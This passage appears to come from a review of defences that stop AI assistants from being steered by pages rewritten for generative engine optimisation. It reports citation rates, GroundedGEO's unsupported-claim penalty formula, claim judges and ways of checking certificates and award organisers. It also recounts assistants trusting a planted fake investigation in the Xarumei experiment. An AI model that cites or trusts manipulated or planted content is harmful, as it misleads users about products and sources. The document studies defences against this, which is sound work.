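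Together, the ranking model and the rules cut five assistants' average citation rate for the rewritten pages from 50.3% to 6.2%, and they also worked on GEO methods that weren't in the training cases. Citations of the other pages rose slightly. On GPT-5.5, the ranking model and the rules each brought the rate down to about 10% on their own, but the rules also reduced citations of the other pages by 13%, which is some of the same side effect that a general warning had.

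A common alternative is to filter out text with high *perplexity*, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. This filter caught 15 of the 616 rewritten pages (2.4%) and wrongly flagged 252 of the 5,544 others (4.5%). The rewritten pages were, if anything, more predictable than the others.

GEO Defender's low rate isn't clearly a good result, though. A random page had a 50% chance of being among the five the assistant saw, and the rewritten pages were there in 56% of cases, so rewriting had given them only a modest advantage at that stage. The defence took away far more, since the assistants almost stopped citing these pages, whose facts had supposedly not changed. A clinic that hired a copywriter to make its advice clearer might disappear from answers in the same way. Yu and colleagues treat rewriting for style as legitimate, and SCI-Defense flagged only 1.7% of such rewrites.

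### Checking claims against outside evidence

Because of the identifiability gap, an assistant can't tell from a claim's wording whether it is supported. *GroundedGEO*, a system by Xia and colleagues, compares each claim on a page with a supplied collection of evidence. Their benchmark has 50 shopping queries with five products each. For each query, they wrote 13 versions of one product's description and left the other four products unchanged. They put each list in three different orders, which gave 1,950 cases. The evidence came from listing records, buyers' reviews and certification registries.

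The system lowers a product's relevance score in proportion to its unsupported claims:

new score = original score − λU.

U counts only claims that matter to the query. It is the number of unsupported claims on the page divided by the largest number of claims, supported or not, on any one page in the comparison. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a supplement's page scores 80 and makes three relevant claims, about its dose, a purity test and an award, and no other page makes more than three. If the evidence supports only the dose claim, U is 2/3. With λ at 40, the page loses 26.7 points and drops to 53.3, below a rival that scores 70 and has support for all its claims. If records of the test and the award turn up, the page's score returns to 80, even though its text is the same.

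The table shows how often each version of the description reached the top three. The middle column uses the labels the researchers assigned when they wrote the descriptions, and they treat these labels as correct.

| Description | No penalty | λ = 40, researchers' labels | λ = 40, best automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Added detail, supported | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Added detail, irrelevant to the query | 75% | 75% | 75% |
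| Added detail, unsupported | 65% | 43% | 47% |
| Unsupported detail worded as if from a third party | 61% | 39% | 39% |

No honest description lost its place under the researchers' labels, but the set-up guaranteed this because none contained claims labelled as unsupported. The first column shows that the model that gave the original scores already ranked invented detail below a plain description. The experiment therefore shows that the formula can demote unsupported pages, but not how well it would correct a model that gives them higher scores.

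In practice, a person or a program has to label the claims. Xia and colleagues had two people label 370 claims from ten queries, then tested three automatic judges against those labels. They had decided in advance that a judge should reach 0.75 on macro-F1 and 0.60 on a measure of agreement beyond chance. Macro-F1 averages accuracy across the five labels, counting rare labels as much as common ones. All three judges failed, and the best scored 0.37 on macro-F1 and 0.44 on agreement.

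That standard may have been too strict for this purpose. The researchers' labels matched the human labels on 91% of claims, but their macro-F1 of 0.69 would also have failed, partly because the researchers never used one of the five labels. The penalty depends only on whether a claim is unsupported. The best judge found 82% of the unsupported claims, wrongly penalised 4% of the others, and produced rankings close to those based on the researchers' labels. Another judge found only 27% of the unsupported claims.

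The human labels harmed honest pages more than the automatic ones did. On the ten queries, they cut the share of plain descriptions in the top three from 70% to 40%. The whole drop came from five basic statements about what the product was, which the annotators had marked as unsupported. Under the formula, such disputes hurt short pages most. A page that loses its only relevant claim loses the full 40 points if no rival makes more than one, whereas a page that loses one claim of three loses 13.3 points. Xia and colleagues have not determined whether the annotators made mistakes or used a different standard.

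Missing evidence also hurts honest sellers. The researchers removed the records behind some of the supported claims without changing the descriptions. The share of these descriptions in the top three fell from 75% to 60% with half of the records gone, and to 45% with all of them gone, almost as low as the 43% for invented detail. A small company with a good supplement but little outside coverage could be in that position, and a better judge wouldn't help because the evidence would still be missing.

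A lax award would escape the penalty, because the organiser's list of winners would count as support for it.

### Checking the certificate with its issuer

The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Truly Organic, which had altered another firm's organic certificate to pass it off as its own. The case shows why an assistant should look for evidence that the seller doesn't control.

A forgery based on a real certificate can keep the real layout, standard and issuer, so an assistant that examines only the document is unlikely to detect it. Confirming that the issuer and the certificate number exist may not be enough either. The assistant has to ask the issuer, or search its records, to learn which company holds the certificate and which products it covers. It should find those records itself instead of following a link on the seller's page, since a forger can also make a false registry.

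Registry records are often hard to find. The evidence for Xia and colleagues' 50 queries included 943 items from product listings but only 13 from registry checks. A missing entry may mean that a certificate is false, or that the registry is out of date or lists the company under its legal name. An assistant that finds no entry therefore has good reason to say it couldn't confirm the certificate, but less reason to call the seller dishonest.

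### Checking the curator

Professional fact-checkers often leave a page to see what others say about its publisher, a practice known as *lateral reading*. Researchers have tried to automate a similar check for news outlets. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024) used language models to write a short report on an outlet. A model first drafted the report without searching. The system then ran seven standard searches on different aspects of the outlet, extracted answers from the results and added them to the draft. It excluded the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check and any site that linked to it, which would keep the system from copying the rating site's verdict.

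*MEDIAREF* (2026) builds a public collection of such reports. They cover topics such as an outlet's history, owners, political bias and fact-checking record, with links to the evidence. An automated fact-checker can use them to decide which sources to prefer. An assistant can learn from a report, but not from a single score, why an outlet is unreliable and whether the reason matters for the question.

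These reports are about news outlets, but a report on an award's organiser could follow the same steps. It would need to cover who owns the organiser, who pays it, what the judges examine, and how many products enter and win. The numbers of entrants and winners are especially useful because they limit how much an award can prove. If a share *g* of all entrants are good and a share *w* of all entrants win, a winner's chance of being good can't be higher than *g*/*w*. For example, if 20% of the supplements entered for an award work and 90% win a prize, the chance that a winning supplement works is at most 22%, however expert the judges are. A low share of winners is less informative, since an organiser could choose a few winners at random.

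Background searches can also return material written by the seller. In the Xarumei experiment, several assistants trusted a fake investigation over the company's own statements, and a seller could plant a flattering history of an award in the same way. A report is most useful when it draws on sources with no stake in the award, such as company registers and regulators' decisions. The organiser's published entry terms are also useful, even though the organiser has a stake, because it is unlikely to falsely admit to charging every winner for a logo.

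The assistant should also check whether several endorsements share an origin. Signs include matching text, a common owner, the same press release, and payments from the same seller. Each sign can mislead. For example, two honest reviewers may quote the same specifications. An assistant that discounted linked pages using a rule as loose as *GEOHunter*'s could penalise honest ones.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* found that telling Gemini 2.5 Pro that three copies came from one source made it more sceptical of them than of a single report. It might be safer for the software to remove the copies and show the model one report from each source. This would work better for exact copies than for reviews by people who used the same press kit but ran their own tests.
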